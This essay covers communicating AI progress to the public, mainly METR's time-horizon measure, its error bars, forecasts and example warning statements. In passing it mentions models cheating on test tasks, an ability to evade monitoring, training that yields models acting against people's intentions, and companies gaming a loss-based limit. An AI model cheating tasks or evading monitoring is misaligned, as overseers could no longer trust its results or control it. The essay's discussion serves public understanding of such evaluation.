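Potter and colleagues (2018) showed New Zealanders a warning of a hypothetical severe storm, with or without its expected impacts (*The Influence of Impact-Based Severe Weather Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Intended Protective Actions*). People who read about the impacts understood them better and were more concerned, but were hardly more likely to say they would act. *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) had more encouraging results. Americans who read about worse consequences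 from a hypothetical tornado were more likely to say they would protect themselves, up to a point. The most severe descriptions also made more of them want to leave home, which can be more dangerous in a tornado than sheltering.

Weather forecasters can estimate damage from wind speed because engineers have inspected thousands of wrecked houses. Nobody has done equivalent work to link AI test results to real-world harm. Writers can fairly describe a test result as "can do, without help, a programming job that takes a specialist a morning". "Can shut down a hospital" is a prediction about criminals, hospitals and defences, and it needs its own evidence, even if it sounds like another description of the same result.

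### Cones and curves

An accurate picture can mislead as badly as an exaggerated sentence. The National Hurricane Center's maps use a cone to show where the centre of a storm will probably go, and the cone is drawn wide enough to contain about two-thirds of recent forecast errors. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad et al., 2007) reports that many Floridians took the cone for the area the storm would damage and thought they were safe outside it. Others looked only at the line down the middle. In August 2004 that line showed Hurricane Charley heading for Tampa, and people in Punta Gorda, about 80 miles to the south but still inside the cone, were surprised when the storm hit them.

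A reader could also easily mistake the error bars on an AI chart for the range of things a model might do. If researchers estimate that a model can handle tasks of between 5 and 66 hours, that range shows how uncertain they are about one number, the length of task the model can handle.

A chart's scale also affects how well readers understand it. On a linear scale, each step up the axis adds the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies by the same amount, so steady doubling looks like a straight line. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same death counts on one scale or the other. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The scale also changed people's level of worry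 and their policy preferences. A Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues (2020) found no effect on support for confinement, so the effect on understanding is better established than the effect on policy preferences.

Neither a linear nor a logarithmic axis shows AI progress well. Suppose a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete runs up to 16 hours, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of 4 minutes. On a linear axis, GPT-4 sits at 0.4% of the height, so most of the history is invisible and the latest models seem to rise from nothing. On a logarithmic axis that starts at one minute, GPT-4 sits at 20% of the height, and readers may see a gentle slope. A sentence that gives two dated figures avoids both problems.

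### How METR estimates a time horizon

People who warn about AI show METR's plot of time horizons more often than any other chart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the estimation method, which has several steps, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds statistical details.

1. METR assembles tasks with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. The set behind its May 2026 figures has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of speeding up a tool for testing stock trades, which takes programmers about eight hours.
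2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 1, 2 and 4 hours count as 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure.
3. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

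ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *α* reflects how able the model is, and *β* how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of *t* at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. To get error bars, METR repeats the calculation many times on random samples of the tasks.

A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that it was about a fifth as long, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6. A model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours would then have a 50% horizon of about 15 hours. For a job that needed 98% reliability, the same curve would give a horizon of about 10 minutes. METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high, so the 10 minutes is only an illustration, but it shows why a long horizon doesn't mean a manager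 can hand over a day's work without checking it.

A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks much faster than a person, so the horizon is not the time the model spends working. The model also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

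### How far to trust the figures

The error bars are wide. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The researcher who wrote the note had helped devise the measure, but had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

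The intervals have widened because the test set has few tasks that are too hard for the latest models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few such tasks, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When hard tasks are scarce, statistical choices affect the estimates more. In March METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

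The trend in METR's time horizons is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the data on how long tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the slope stays the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length, which is possible because the times for most of the longest tasks are estimated rather than measured.

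Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result is a reason not to treat every doubling in task length as an equal step.

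The most important criticisms concern what the tasks represent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that decided the results for 2025, and that AI companies train their models on exactly these kinds of work. METR itself found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, as a person would. In its January note, METR put one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

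In November, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the models are improving at this too. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated the best of them "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below it.

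Work inside companies is even messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the chart-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam's title goes too far, because METR has said repeatedly that its tasks are tidier than real work, but his figures are a strong objection to presenting the chart as a measure of real work.

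### Other yardsticks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model gains more from passing a test that most other models fail. The index covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks, and one failed benchmark matters less.

The score's drawback for a public warning is that it has no natural unit. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with an interval of about 152 to 158. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166. Few people could say what the extra 12 points enable a model to do. The single score also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software,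 164 to 167.

Epoch found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's horizons also grew faster that year. This agreement is some evidence that the acceleration was real, but it is weaker than it looks, because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark, and companies had just learned to train models intensively on such tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

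AI companies have another measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made public in November 2026. Before a model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right continuation a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options.

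Pachocki proposed that companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits, and not cross each limit until they could monitor and understand AI's behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own figures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, lists three of these drawbacks.

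Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when companies reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 (137) before the more capable o3 (149). Companies could also stay within the limit by making a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. And a cap on pretraining alone would push them to do more of the later training, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

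Kaplan works for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but the last objection also reflects badly on Anthropic, which says that flaws in this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents. He would track loss together with a model's ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The case against using loss in a public warning is simpler, because hardly anyone who heard that a company's loss had fallen by 0.05 would know whether to worry.

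### Extending the trend by a year

In May 2026 the best 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

3.1 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours

On the long-run trend since 2019, AI time horizons have doubled about every seven months. Accounts of the more recent trend put the doubling time at about four months. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

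| Doubling time | November 2026 | May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 8.8 hours | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | 9.8 hours | 31 hours |

The choice of trend alone changes the one-year forecast by a factor of three. The starting point could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which METR says was the usual size of its error bars before it began to run out of tasks. If we allow for both and exclude the fastest rate, the forecast ranges from about 5 to 50 hours.

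METR's November results allow an early check of the forecasts. Faisal reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. He does not give the success rate, but METR's headline figures are usually for 50%. If a working week is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about 8 hours, which is closer to the four-month forecast than to the seven-month one. Naam's ratios give almost 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times 16 minutes), which fits the four-month forecast, but about 6 hours for Google (41 times 9 minutes), which is closer to the seven-month one. METR had also changed its tasks and estimated most of the human times, and Naam's chart-based figures are conversions from Epoch's index. The slower trend is therefore still possible, although METR's reported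 doubling time does not yet show the expected slowdown.

### Three statements from the same data

Suppose that three people had written about the May figure when it came out. The first overclaims.

> AI can now do three hours of a professional's work on its own. By next spring it will do three days' worth, and no hospital will be safe.

The writer generalizes from tidy software tasks to professional work as a whole, and says "can" when the model succeeds four times in five. The three-day figure is based on the faster trend, with no mention of the slower one, and "will" presents a guess as a certainty. In the last clause, the writer treats what a model can do as what somebody will do with it. A reader who checks any of these claims will find a flaw, and may then doubt the measurement too, even though it is sound.

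The second statement is empty.

AI is advancing rapidly, and experts disagree about what this means. It could bring great benefits and serious risks, so we should take it seriously.

No result in May 2027 could contradict this, so nobody could object to it, and it gives readers no reason to change their minds.

The third is longer.

In May 2026 METR estimated that the best AI model it had tested would succeed about four times in five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The true task length could easily be half or twice that. If progress continues at its recent or its long-run pace, the task length in May 2027 should be between 5 and 50 hours. A result below 5 hours would mean progress had slowed. The test tasks are tidy and marked automatically, and models do worse on messier work. Rising capability will probably lead to more attacks on hospitals, because a break-in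 takes many steps, but this is a separate prediction, and defenders can use the same models. By the end of June, hospitals should check that they can restore patient records from a copy that is not connected to their network.

Each part of it prevents a particular misunderstanding.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A dated measurement | Readers compare the claim with a chatbot they tried two years ago |
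| A range | A later estimate of two hours looks like a false alarm |
| What the test leaves out | Someone who sees a model make a silly mistake decides that the result was fake |
| A separate step from capability to harm | A reader who doubts the harm rejects the measurement as well |
| A result that would prove it wrong | Nobody can say afterwards whether the writer was right |
| An action | Even a reader who believes it all has nothing to do |

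The statement is about five times as long as either of the others, so an editor would shorten it. The date, the range and the action should be the last parts cut, since a reader can use them without the rest. The range should be in numbers, because van der Bles and colleagues found that vague hedges reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. It also helps to give the figures for May 2027 along with the doubling time, because people tend to underestimate anything that keeps doubling.

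### Showing the same task over time

Some people believe in a change more readily if they can see it. Since 2024 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, has asked new models to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Ethan Mollick has done something similar with pictures of an otter using wifi on an aeroplane. Anyone can look at these pictures in date order and see the improvement without knowing what a benchmark is.

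A drawing of a pelican is poor evidence of hacking ability, but the same method would work with a more relevant task, such as finding a security flaw planted in a copy of a hospital's booking system. The demonstrator would run last year's model and this year's side by side, with identical instructions. Officials took the danger of hacking more seriously after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. This is some reason to think that watching a capability would impress them more than seeing a curve on a chart.

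Demonstrations are easy to rig, even by accident. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time and someone records ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one success to show is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An honest demonstrator chooses the task before seeing any results, says how many attempts the model made, and shows the failures too. Running the task live helps because the demonstrator can't pick the best recording. The task also has to be one that companies have no special reason to train for, and it needs replacing once every model succeeds at it, as METR found with its own tasks.

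### Building a record

Forecasters earn trust by publishing predictions that other people can score. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to a range of about 15 to 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote in March that her forecast already seemed much too low, and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. The working week that Faisal reported in November is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, although the year is not over and METR's tasks have changed. Because she gave dates and numbers, anyone can see that her first forecast was probably too low and her second too high.

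The usual way to score predictions of yes-or-no events is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people predict the same ten AI milestones, and seven of the milestones happen on time.

| Probability given to every milestone | Brier score |
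|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.27 |

Someone who gives each of ten AI milestones a 95% chance, and sees seven of them happen, scores worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time. Ten predictions are enough to reveal that much overconfidence, because if each milestone had a 95% chance and they were independent, three or more would fail only about 1% of the time.

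Someone with such a record deserves to be believed about how fast AI is improving. That credibility doesn't extend to their views on extinction, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between those views and accuracy on short-term questions. But many people who doubt the warnings doubt the claims about present models and the trend, and a good record on those claims could persuade them within a few years.

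### Testing these methods on AI audiences

The experiments on probabilities, ranges, expected impacts and chart scales concerned other subjects, mostly weather, climate and COVID-19. Researchers have tested how people respond to arguments about AI risk, as at the Harvard talk, but nobody seems to have tested whether error bars, dated demonstrations or scored forecasts change what people believe about AI's capabilities. The advice to use them is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe for ranges, which did not reduce trust much on any subject that van der Bles and colleagues tested.

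An experiment could settle much of Schneider's dilemma for AI. Researchers would show each participant one of the three statements about METR's figure, ask how much they believed it, and offer them an action such as signing up for a free check of their backups. A month later, the researchers would tell all participants that the horizon had grown more slowly than the faster trend implied, and give them a new warning from the same source. If vividness is what matters, the overclaiming statement should produce the most sign-ups, and its readers should heed the second warning as much as other participants do. If overstatement makes people less likely to believe warnings, those readers should heed the second warning least.
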